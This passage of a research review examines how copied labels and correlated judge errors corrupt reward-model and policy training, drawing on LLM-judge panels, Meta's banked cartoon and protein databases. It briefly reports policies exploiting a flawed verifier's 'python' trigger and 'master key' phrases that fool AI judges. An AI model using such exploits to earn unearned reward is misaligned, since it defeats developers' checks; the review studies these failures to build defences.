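Kohli examined the opposite arrangement, in which several judges assess the same item. Nine language models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges' votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

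All nine judges were right on 290 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. If the judges had erred independently, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one pair. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

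Difficulty explains less here than it might in Xin's data. Kohli divided the pairs into three levels of human disagreement and simulated independent judges with the real judges' error rates at each level. This accounted for only 7 percent of the 22-point gap between actual and predicted accuracy, and using ten levels raised the share to 13.5 percent. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for a language model, so some of the remaining gap may come from questions that are easy for people and hard for models.

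Using models from different companies helped little. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot replies, the panel had 1.99 effective votes. That task is the closest to labeling data for a reward model.

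Adding judges doesn't solve the problem either. At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited panel would provide about 2.6 effective votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on three tasks of this kind. Methods that give some judges more weight closed at most 11 percent of Kohli's gap between actual and predicted accuracy, apart from one method that was too unstable to rely on.

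A developer might ask a panel like this to check a human's judgment of a cluster before copying it to the cluster's other members. Agreement among the judges would be weaker evidence than if their errors were independent. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected for independent judges.

### How noisy preference datasets are

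Estimates of the noise in public preference data differ enormously. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Cleanlab to five datasets. Cleanlab flags a label when a model trained on other items confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Items | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
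| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The two highest figures can't be taken as the share of human mistakes. If 47.8 percent of the choices between two replies were wrong, the labels would be little better than coin flips. Pan and colleagues give few details of how they applied Cleanlab, but they seem to have split each comparison into a preferred reply labeled "good" and a rejected one labeled "bad." The table lists 321,600 items, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Wu used.

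Splitting comparisons this way creates contradictions even when every rater is right. Suppose one rater prefers an excellent reply to a mediocre one, and another prefers a similar mediocre reply to a terrible one. Both are correct, but one mediocre reply is labeled "bad" and the other "good," and a model that scores replies one at a time cannot match both labels. The three datasets with low figures contain a rating for each reply, so they don't have this problem.

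The model making the predictions also affects the result. Wu's smaller reward model, trained on unaltered HH-RLHF labels, matched only about 67 percent of the test labels. Some of the mismatches must have been the model's mistakes, and a program that relies on a weak model will count such mistakes as label errors.

A low figure is no more reliable as a measure of copied errors, because labels copied across a misjudged cluster all agree and Cleanlab would not flag them. If another rater had judged a few similar replies correctly, the program might flag those correct labels instead.

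Some disagreement reflects different preferences rather than error. If 60 percent of people prefer a short reply and 40 percent prefer a long one, two people chosen at random will disagree 48 percent of the time. Kohli notes that on contested questions the majority label may only record the more popular opinion. Li, Yu and Li therefore compare judges with the full distribution of human answers. In their example, people split 60, 30 and 10 percent among three answers. Counting errors against the majority treats the second and third answers as equally wrong, although the second is three times as popular as the third.

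Copying labels makes such differences of taste matter more. If many people judged the long and short replies separately, the labels would favor short replies by about 60 to 40, and the reward model would learn a small preference for them. But if one person judges the whole cluster, every label reflects that person's taste. The reward model then has a 40 percent chance of learning a strong preference for long replies, even though nobody has made a mistake.

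### A cartoon in Meta's image bank

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps banks of images that its reviewers have found to break its rules. Software converts each image into a string of data called a hash, searches for matching images and can remove every match automatically. A single decision to bank an image can therefore affect all its copies, including those posted long before the decision.

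The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes what happened when one of these decisions was wrong. The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overrule them. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest, redrawn to show three officers beating a person on the ground. A reviewer later added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organizations. In January 2022, the software matched the 16-month-old post and removed it. It also removed other copies.

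The reviewer misjudged the cartoon, which broke none of Meta's rules, and Meta eventually reversed every removal. A better matching algorithm would not have helped, because the software had correctly clustered the copies as the same image.

Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this type. This safeguard is much weaker if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misjudges 5 percent of images. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about 0.25 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average among Kohli's AI judges, the figure rises to

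0.05² + 0.39 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.1 percent,

about eight times as high. Nobody has published the correlation for Meta's reviewers, and a political cartoon that shows violence may be easy for two hurried people to misread in the same way.

Appeals exposed the mistake. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 times, or 98 percent. The user whose case reached the Board had lost on appeal because the reviewer upheld the removal under a different rule, on incitement to violence. In each appeal, a human reviewer judged one copy of the cartoon, but a successful appeal didn't remove the cartoon from the bank.

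Meta also had a system that detected unusually high numbers of successful appeals. It alerted engineers at about the time of the removal, but a month later nobody had reviewed the cartoon. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only after the Board selected the case. It then restored the remaining posts and reversed the penalties on users' accounts.

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta start a review when successful appeals are frequent, set time limits for removing wrongly banked images, and publish error rates. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta accepts the first recommendation in part. It expects more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker," which suspends a group of matched images after a small number of successful appeals if the success rate is high enough. Reviewers can also move harmless images to an "ignore"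 bank so that the software doesn't remove them again.

Some teams already removed items with many appeals within 48 hours, but Meta declined to set one time limit for all banks. It also refused to publish error rates for individual banks, arguing that the figures would be confusing without context because a later step may correct an earlier error. Its response contains no data on how well the new measures work.

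### Labels copied from protein to protein

Protein databases have copied labels for decades on a far larger scale. Finding out what a protein does takes laboratory work, so databases usually give a new protein the label of a known protein with a similar sequence. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* cites a 2017 count in which experiments supported only about 7,000 of 214,000 enzyme labels in the UniProt database.

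*Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports that 99 protein entries contained "Putaitve," a misspelling of "putative." Sixty-two of them belonged to eight families of similar proteins, which suggests that software had copied the misspelling along with the rest of the description.

Copied labels can themselves become sources for further copies. Gilks, Audit and colleagues, in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, extend a probability model that they published in 2002 to describe how errors spread this way. A simplified calculation illustrates the danger. Suppose 98 percent of the original labels are right, and each act of copying has a 95 percent chance of choosing a protein that the label fits. If errors never cancel, the share of correct labels is

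0.98 × 0.95ᵏ

after k steps. That gives 93 percent after one step, 76 percent after five and 59 percent after ten. Copying a label once within a cluster stops at the first step. The chain grows if a developer uses the copied labels to label new clusters, or trains a model on them and then uses its output as training data.

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured mislabeling in 37 well-studied families of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. These families belong to six superfamilies, larger groups whose members have similar sequences but may perform different reactions. They tested 7,255 labeled sequences for the patterns and chemical building blocks that each function requires. In three databases that relied mainly on automatic labeling, the average share of wrong labels ranged from 5 to 63 percent across the superfamilies.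 In Swiss-Prot, whose labels experts check by hand, it was close to zero for most families.

Error rates varied widely between families. Within one superfamily, 90 percent of the sequences labeled "mandelate racemase" in the GenBank NR database were mislabeled, compared with none of those labeled "fuconate dehydratase." Schnoes and colleagues found no relation between a family's error rate and its size or the diversity of its sequences. A developer who looks only at the size and spread of clusters could likewise miss the ones with the highest error rates.

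In 85 percent of the errors in that database, the label was more specific than the evidence justified. It often placed the protein in the right superfamily but gave it the wrong function. This resembles a membership error, since the original label could be right for the protein scientists had studied and wrong for its relatives. In *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish errors that begin in a record from labels that software copies to unsuitable records.

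The mandelate racemase label shows that the two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. A membership error affects a minority of a cluster, but this label was wrong for nine-tenths of the proteins that carried it. Similarly, if a rater correctly judged one unusual reply and software copied that judgment to the whole cluster, the label would be wrong for most of the cluster.

Some labels also changed meaning as they spread. Another database used the name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for a broad group of related proteins. Software copied the name to individual proteins, where it seemed to mean that each one performed both reactions. Schnoes and colleagues know of no enzyme in the superfamily that performs both. Similarly, a rater might label a cluster "mostly refusals," and software might record each member as a refusal.

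In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) added errors to the GO database at known rates, measured how much this reduced the accuracy of predictions, and used the results to estimate the original error rate. Their estimate was 49 percent for labels based on sequence similarity and 13 to 18 percent for the others, as of March 2006.

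### Later laboratory tests

In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) checked enzyme labels in the laboratory. They examined 1,058 sequences that the BRENDA enzyme database assigned to one class. Scientists had characterized only 17 of them. Fourteen of those 17 came from organisms such as plants and animals, while more than 90 percent of the sequences in the class came from bacteria, so the characterized sequences were a poor sample of the class.

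The researchers chose 122 varied sequences and produced 65 of the proteins in testable form. Of the 24 proteins with the structural unit typical of the class, 14 performed the expected reaction. The other 41 lacked that unit, and none behaved like a typical member. Six of these acted on only one of the test substances, which suggested a different natural function, and the rest were inactive or gave inconsistent results. Since 78 percent of the sequences in the class lacked the unit, Rembeza and Engqvist concluded that at least that share had the wrong label. Some inactive proteins may have folded incorrectly in the laboratory, but the researchers confirmed four other functions among the mislabeled sequences.

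By 2019, the class had grown to 1,659 sequences, while the number with the typical unit had fallen slightly. The estimated share of wrong labels rose to 87 percent. Across the whole database, nearly 18 percent of sequences had little similarity to any characterized enzyme in their class. This suggests that other classes may also contain wrong labels, but the researchers tested only one class in the laboratory.

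These errors may have started with a few wrong judgments. Scientists initially misidentified one enzyme's reaction, and Rembeza and Engqvist suggest that software then copied its classification to similar proteins. If so, better matching would have spread the mistake more consistently, as it did with Meta's cartoon. The researchers present this only as a possibility, because the databases don't record where each label came from.

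A wrong label can also cause a model to misclassify an item whose own label is correct. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a classifier that assigned a correctly labeled protein to the wrong class with a probability of 1 because a similar protein was mislabeled. Once the researchers corrected that label, the classifier assigned the first protein to the right class. This is the closest parallel in these records to a reward model that learns from a mislabeled cluster, and it shows that correcting a wrong label can fix the errors it causes in other items, if someone finds it.

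Corrections were rare. Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the wrong labels and found that 96 percent had not changed. Only three proteins had received a correct label, and one no longer had any label. In the GenBank archive, the scientists who submitted a record control its label, so other people can't simply fix it. Goudey and colleagues add that databases often don't record the source of a copied label. Someone who corrects the original therefore has no list of the copies that need the same correction.

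### Errors that leave no record

Meta's system was most likely to detect errors that affected many people. Suppose one in 50 users appeals a wrongful removal and an alert requires ten successful appeals. An image with 2,000 copies would produce about 40 appeals and trigger the alert, but one with 100 copies would produce about two and remain in the bank. Fifty images like the second would remove 5,000 posts without triggering an alert. The cartoon case therefore can't show how many images were banked by mistake. Meta barred the Board from publishing even the number of posts removed in this case.

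The protein studies give error rates because the researchers checked labels whether or not anyone had complained. But Schnoes and colleagues chose well-understood families, and they warn that their results don't apply to all labels in the databases. They also chose superfamilies whose members perform different reactions, which makes copying a label riskier. The error rate for less studied proteins could be higher or lower.

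Neither record shows how the errors would affect a reward model or a policy. Meta's software applies a label only to matching images, and proteins don't change in response to their labels the way a policy's replies do. Evasive answers in a mislabeled cluster also have no owner who could appeal the label.

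## Tests of methods that contain shared errors

### Checking a cluster before copying its label

A rater can catch many membership errors by reading several randomly chosen members of a cluster before judging it. If a share i of the members are atypical, n random checks find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − i)ⁿ.

Eleven checks have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one example of a 20 percent minority, such as the evasive answers in cluster A. For about the same chance, a 10 percent minority takes 22 checks and a 5 percent minority takes 45. These figures assume large clusters. Cluster A has only 100 members, so ten checks are enough there.

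Checking a sample saves little work in small clusters. Eleven checks cover about 1 percent of a cluster of 1,000, but in a cluster of 20 with four atypical members, a rater has to read nine to have a 90 percent chance of finding one. The rater also has to choose members at random, because those nearest the center are often the least likely to be atypical.

Finding one evasive answer shows that cluster A is mixed, but not which of the other members are evasive. Sanjoy Dasgupta and Daniel Hsu proposed a way to split mixed clusters in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (2008). Software first arranges the items in a tree, with small clusters merging into larger ones. A person then labels items drawn at random from the current clusters, and the software estimates how mixed each cluster is. When the labels show that a cluster's branches are purer than the cluster itself, the software replaces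 the cluster with its branches. The person labels more items from clusters that still look mixed, and at the end the software gives every item the majority label of its cluster.

If the tree can be cut into m clusters whose majority labels are wrong for a share ε of the items, the procedure is guaranteed, with high probability, to find labels with an error rate not much above ε. The number of questions it needs is roughly proportional to m/ε times a factor that depends on the depth of the tree.

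This saves the rater work if evasive answers have their own branch. If they are scattered among the polite refusals in every branch, m is large and the rater must judge replies almost one at a time. The guarantee also assumes that the rater's answers are correct. A rater who likes warm wording will mark the evasive answers "good," and the mixed cluster will look pure. Nobody seems to have tested the procedure on labels for a reward model.

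A second judge can catch judgment errors if the software copies a label only when both judges agree. As with Meta's reviewers, this works much better when the judges' mistakes are independent. If each judge is wrong in 5 percent of clusters, both are wrong in 0.25 percent when their errors are independent and in 2.6 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Correlated judges also give fewer warnings, because they disagree in about 5 percent of clusters instead of 9.5. Like a majority vote, a second judge does not prevent errors caused by copying a label to atypical members of a cluster.

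Majority-vote training, where the policy supplies its own labels, provides the closest test of checking a label before copying it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, software tried to confirm the majority answer with a formal proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. For three models, average scores on nine benchmarks were about the same as those from training on correct answers (35.40 compared with 35.56 in one case). About 15 percent of the answers the software approved were wrong. But a proof checker is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the policy, whereas two raters with the same guidelines may well make the same mistakes.

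### Softer labels, smaller weights and abstentions

Software doesn't have to copy a label at full strength. If a copied label has probability q of being right for a given pair, the reward model can train on

loss = −q log σ(gap) − (1 − q) log σ(−gap),

which is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(q / (1 − q)). A developer could set q to 0.95 for typical members of two clusters, which gives a gap of 2.9 points, and lower it toward the boundary. At q = 0.6 the gap is 0.4 points, and at q = 0.5 the pair has no preferred order.

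Soft labels with a q that falls toward the edge of a cluster would prevent the overconfidence that comes from unanimous copies, but they would not correct a misjudged cluster. Its typical members would still get a gap of 2.9 points in the wrong direction. Researchers have tested soft labels with the same q for every pair, but apparently not with a q that varies in this way.

A second option is to weight each judgment by its cluster's effective sample size. At an intraclass correlation of 0.25, a cluster of 20 would get a weight of 3.5 and a cluster of 100 a weight of 3.9, so a large cluster could no longer outweigh many small ones. This recommendation also comes from theory. Drawing fewer pairs per judgment, as Kompatscher and colleagues did, has a similar effect, but they didn't measure how it changes the harm from wrong labels. Weighting limits the effect of a mistaken click but can't reverse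 its direction.

The evidence for abstaining is better. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on about 17,000 math problems, using majority answers as labels. Performance rose at first and then fell sharply. When they used the answer key to remove the wrong labels, training stayed stable, which suggests that those labels caused most of the drop.

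A developer without an answer key has to guess which labels to remove. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier that used the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and the split of its votes to predict whether the majority answer was right. They kept the majority labels that the classifier rated most likely to be right, obtained correct answers for another 20 percent of the problems and dropped the remaining problems. They also multiplied each advantage by the predicted probability that the label was right. At the best setting for the 4-billion-parameter model, they kept majority labels for 25 percent of the problems, so more than half went unused.

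Wang and colleagues also tried four simpler methods of choosing which 20 percent of problems to label correctly. With each method, training on those problems alone gave better results than adding majority labels for the other 80 percent, apparently because the wrong majority labels did more harm than the right ones did good.

However, dropping everything doubtful can also do harm. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's review used a verifier whose approvals were right only 25 to 39 percent of the time. Giving extra weight to the votes it approved beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using it as a strict filter made the results worse. Abstaining also leaves gaps in a reward model's training data. If the software drops every reply that falls between a refusal and an evasion, the reward model still has to score such replies when the policy produces them.

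### Correcting for a known error rate

Some methods leave wrong labels in the data and change the training to compensate. They start from the false-positive rate (FPR) and the false-negative rate (FNR), and assume that errors are random among examples with the same correct label.

Backward correction changes the reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each observed reward r with

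corrected reward = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

With an FPR of 10 percent and an FNR of 20 percent, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. A right output gets the higher reward 80 percent of the time and the lower one 20 percent of the time, so its average reward is exactly 1. The average for a wrong output is exactly 0.

Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, they instead divided by an estimate of the standard deviation without noise. With one reward model, the corrected rewards alone lowered accuracy from 76.5 to 72.8 percent, and adding the new divisor raised it to 79.1 percent.

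The first test of the method used grade-school math problems, with random flips at known rates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training with Dr. GRPO.

| Model | FPR | FNR | No noise | Noise, no correction | Noise, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 10% | 20% | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 40% | 50% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
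| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 10% | 20% | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 40% | 50% | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

They then replaced the planted errors with those of real reward models and estimated the two rates from about 1,500 labeled answers. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points on math problems and by 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming problems. They altered numbers in correct answers to get enough wrong ones for the estimate, so the estimated rates may not match the reward models' error rates on a policy's own mistakes.

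In the third row of the table, the corrected model did better than the model trained without noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, which discourages overfitting. The correction may also have helped for a simpler reason. In Dr. GRPO, it multiplies every advantage by the same number, here 1/0.7, or about 1.4, so the policy learns faster relative to the penalty for drifting from its original behavior. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe an earlier correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in the learning rate.

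Forward correction keeps the observed labels and accounts for their errors in the training calculation. When a model learns from labels, the correction replaces its predicted probability p that a label is correct with (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where ε is the chance of a flip, before computing the loss. In policy training, the correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). Rewarded outputs get a weight of FNR and rejected ones get FNR − 1. The average weight is then zero for right outputs and −(1 − FPR − FNR) for wrong ones, where FPR is the false-positive rate, so the policy still moves away from wrong outputs.

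Gupta and Joshi summarize tests by Cai and colleagues in which a small verifier estimated the false-negative rate during training by rechecking about 10 percent of the rejected answers. When the false negatives depended on an answer's format, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Why an average correction fails on a misjudged cluster

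If all clusters are pure and a rater misjudges 5 percent of them, both error rates across the whole dataset are 5 percent, and backward correction divides every signal by 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9.

| Clusters | Share | Signal from copied labels | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 95% | 1 | 1.11 |
| Misjudged | 5% | −1 | −1.11 |
| Average | | 0.9 | 1 |

After the correction, the average is right, but the signal in the misjudged clusters still points the wrong way and is 11 percent stronger than before. A correction with one pair of error rates can only rescale the signal. The developer would have to know which clusters were misjudged to reverse the signal only there, and could then change their labels instead.

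Wrong answer keys cause the same difficulty, because each key is wrong for every output the policy writes for that problem. Zhu and Kang replaced half the keys in a math dataset with the model's own wrong answers and gave forward correction the true noise rates, which a developer wouldn't normally know. Forward correction still did not consistently improve on plain GRPO, and neither did four other modifications of GRPO meant to make training more stable or less biased. All five were 3.1 to 7.3 points less accurate than plain GRPO with correct keys.

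The result was similar for human errors in the database queries. Forward correction left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected queries and did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. It made one model with 120 billion parameters significantly worse. Of the remedies in Gupta and Joshi's review, only rechecking the labels worked against wrong answer keys.

### Losses that treat comparisons differently

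Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the policy's own change in probabilities as a score, so the gap between a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ is

h = β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ the original one. The loss is −log σ(h), the same as for a Bradley–Terry reward model.

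Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, applies backward correction to this loss. If each label has the same probability ε of being flipped, the loss is

[−(1 − ε) log σ(h) + ε log σ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. DPO pushes the two replies in a pair apart with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p = σ(h) is the probability that the policy's scores assign to the given label. Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to that strength for every pair. At ε = 0.2, the strength rises from 0.5 to 0.83 for a pair with p = 0.5, and from 0.01 to 0.34 for a pair with p = 0.99. Random flips would offset this extra push by giving some similar pairs the opposite label, but a misjudged cluster contains no such pairs.

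An alternative called conservative DPO uses soft labels with the same q = 1 − ε for every pair. The strength of its update is 1 − p − ε, which falls to zero when p reaches 1 − ε.

*When Human Preferences Flip* replaces the single ε with a separate estimate for each comparison. Its loss is −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)], the forward correction with a varying ε. A logistic regression estimates ε from the lengths of the two replies, how predictable their text is to the policy, and the gap between the policy's scores for them. If the estimate rises above 50 percent, training reverses the label.

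The test used a randomly generated rule of the same mathematical form to select which labels to flip. The table shows a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unaltered comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
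| Separate ε for each comparison | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO did slightly better than ordinary DPO when 20 percent of the labels were flipped, but worse at 40 percent. Estimating ε separately preserved nearly all the accuracy. The advantage was also large for an 8-billion-parameter model, which reached 78.9 percent accuracy with 40 percent of the labels flipped, compared with 65.0 percent for DPO.

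This test favored the method because the flips followed a rule that a logistic regression can learn. The researchers made the test somewhat harder by restricting the method to the lengths of the replies. Human errors might depend on something else, such as whether a warm reply answers the question.

When all the labels in a cluster agree, the loss also can't be used to tell whether they are all right or all wrong, because it stays the same if ε becomes 1 − ε and p becomes 1 − p. Deciding between the two requires information from outside the cluster, such as what the model has learned from other comparisons. The method relies on such information in its warm-up stage, which uses the partly trained policy to fit the flip estimates first. On another dataset with 20 percent of the labels flipped, leaving out the warm-up lowered accuracy from 98.6 to 85.0 percent in one configuration.

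### Methods that look for labels out of place

Pan and colleagues drop labels that don't fit those of similar replies. Their method, SelectiveRM, relies on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. For every pair of replies i and j, the software calculates

cost = squared distance between their vectors + loss between the label of i and the predicted score of j.

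The software then matches only a share κ of the labels with predictions, choosing matches that keep the total difference in texts and scores as small as possible. Suppose someone has mislabeled a polite refusal as bad. Its label differs from the high predictions for similar refusals, and its text differs from those of bad replies. The software therefore tends to leave that label unmatched, and training ignores it for that step.

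Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on three datasets after flipping some of the training labels. Compared with no correction, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Forward correction reduced the error only to 0.080, 0.117 and 0.083, respectively. The best of the 14 other methods came close to SelectiveRM, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Most of SelectiveRM's benefit came from leaving some labels unmatched. On HelpSteer, doing this without considering the distance between texts reduced the error to 0.065.

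The better reward model also led to a somewhat safer policy. On three safety tests, a Qwen model trained with SelectiveRM scored 0.745, 0.268 and 0.684, compared with 0.727, 0.217 and 0.658 without correction. The method worked best when κ was close to the share of correct labels, so the developer needs a reasonable estimate of that share.

SelectiveRM relies on the assumption that correct labels agree better with similar replies than wrong labels do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail if errors resemble a systematic pattern, and copied labels produce such errors. The evasive answers in cluster A have the same label as the polite refusals around them, so SelectiveRM can easily match them. Like Cleanlab, it might instead reject the few correct labels that contradict them.

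Noise also varies from one part of a dataset to another. *Learning with Non-Uniform Label Noise*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, introduces ClusterCL, which looks for wrong labels separately in each cluster of images. Every epoch, it clusters the images by the current model's features, treats the labels with relatively low loss in each cluster as clean, and learns from the remaining images without their labels. A single loss threshold for all the data would discard most labels in a difficult cluster, including many correct ones.

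The test used photographs labeled by humans, and about 40 percent of the labels were wrong. The error rate was 21 percent in one cluster and 61 percent in another. With 5,000 training images, ClusterCL recovered 88 percent of the correct labels, while an equally precise competing method recovered 82 percent. ClusterCL's final accuracy was 76 percent, compared with 70 percent for the best alternative. With all 50,000 images, its accuracy advantage shrank to 0.1 points.

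These human labels varied within each cluster, so the model could learn which labels were unusual. When every item in a cluster has a copy of the same label, the loss can only help find unusual items. That might expose some of the evasive answers in cluster A as membership errors. But if the rater misjudged a cluster, the method would keep its typical members with the wrong label.

### Fresh checks while the policy trains

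Once training starts, the policy's own outputs are the best place to look for errors that matter. In the earlier example, evasive answers that score 1 point too high grow from 13 to 53 percent of replies. The chance that a person reading five random replies will see at least one therefore rises from 50 to 98 percent, though the reader must still recognize it as an error.

Checks made before training also go out of date. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one. In another study, which trained policies on medical questions with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the replies didn't meet rose from 39 to 65 percent. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training.

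Where to spend the checks is a separate question. Wang and colleagues compared random and targeted relabeling, with correct answers for 20 percent of the problems in each case. They measured how much a correction would change the learning signal by the distance between two lists of advantages:

corrective gap = √(sum over outputs of (correct advantage − current advantage)²).

Suppose five of eight outputs give the same wrong answer, two give the right one and one gives another wrong answer. The majority label rewards the five and penalizes the two, and the corrective gap is 5.3. Under simplifying assumptions about how the outputs affect the model, the update from the majority label has a cosine similarity of −0.75 with the correct update, where −1 would be exactly opposite. If none of the eight outputs is right, the corrective gap is 2.8, because the correct label would only remove a misleading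 signal. If the majority is right, the gap is zero.

Calculating this gap requires the correct answer, so in practice a second classifier predicts it. The table gives average scores on six math tests.

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% corrected, majority answers for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
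| 20% with the largest true gap corrected, majority answers for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% corrected by predicted gap, doubtful labels dropped | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for all problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random relabeling was no better than no relabeling. On average, it corrects only a fifth of the wrong labels, and the rest can still reinforce themselves. Targeting helped the two larger models by about 3 points but didn't help the smallest, even with perfect knowledge of the gap. The best results came from combining targeting with abstention, so the comparison is weaker evidence for targeting alone than it might appear from the bottom rows.

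In group-level feedback, a developer could relabel whole clusters instead of single outputs. Rechecking a random 10 of 50 clusters would find, on average, a fifth of the misjudged clusters. The developer would probably find more of the misjudged clusters that affect training by rechecking those most similar to the policy's new outputs, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Trusted rewards, better judges and better verifiers

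Occasional trusted rewards can keep a policy from settling into behavior that earns a false reward, though they may not remove that behavior. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed verifier with a perfect one. When they used the perfect verifier on every tenth step, training that had plateaued was only delayed. Training with the "python" trigger, which had collapsed before, still collapsed at that frequency, but a little more slowly. Preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step.

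In most cases the policy kept using the trigger even then. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted everything and no longer gave a learning signal, so the policy learned only from the trusted steps.

A program supplied the trusted rewards in this experiment, and people would struggle to grade outputs as quickly. A run had up to 500 steps with 256 outputs each, so checking every tenth step of a full-length run means grading 12,800 outputs. At 30 seconds per output, that would take one person about 107 hours.

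Combining several AI judges is cheaper, but a plain majority vote repeats their shared mistakes. Correlation-aware methods are designed to separate an output's quality from other influences that affect several judges at once. Gupta and Joshi report that one such method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralized two "master keys," short phrases that make judges approve almost anything. In Kohli's tests, however, giving some judges more weight helped little. Neither study trained a policy with the combined verdicts.

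A developer can also repair a judge after finding an error. In another study in the review, researchers searched for phrases that fooled a judge and then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses on two datasets disappeared. But a new search still found phrases that the repaired judges wrongly accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time. Correcting one cluster of evasive answers might likewise leave a reward model overrating other kinds of evasion.

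Developers could also use different verifiers for different types of answer, since Xin found that errors were much more strongly correlated for some types than for others. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept on average 86 to 93 percent of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58 percent in general science. This suggests using simple rules where correct answers vary only in formatting, and a more capable verifier elsewhere.

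No study in the review seems to have trained a policy with verifiers assigned by answer type. The nearest test used a small model to recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6 percent longer. Another verifier was far more accurate than the rules on fixed answers, but it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A verifier's overall accuracy poorly predicts how much it will help, because training depends on which errors remain.

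### How strong the evidence is

Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defense during policy training against errors that the policy can exploit, and each of those seven covered one task or a few models. No test in the table involved one person's judgment of a cluster of chatbot replies.

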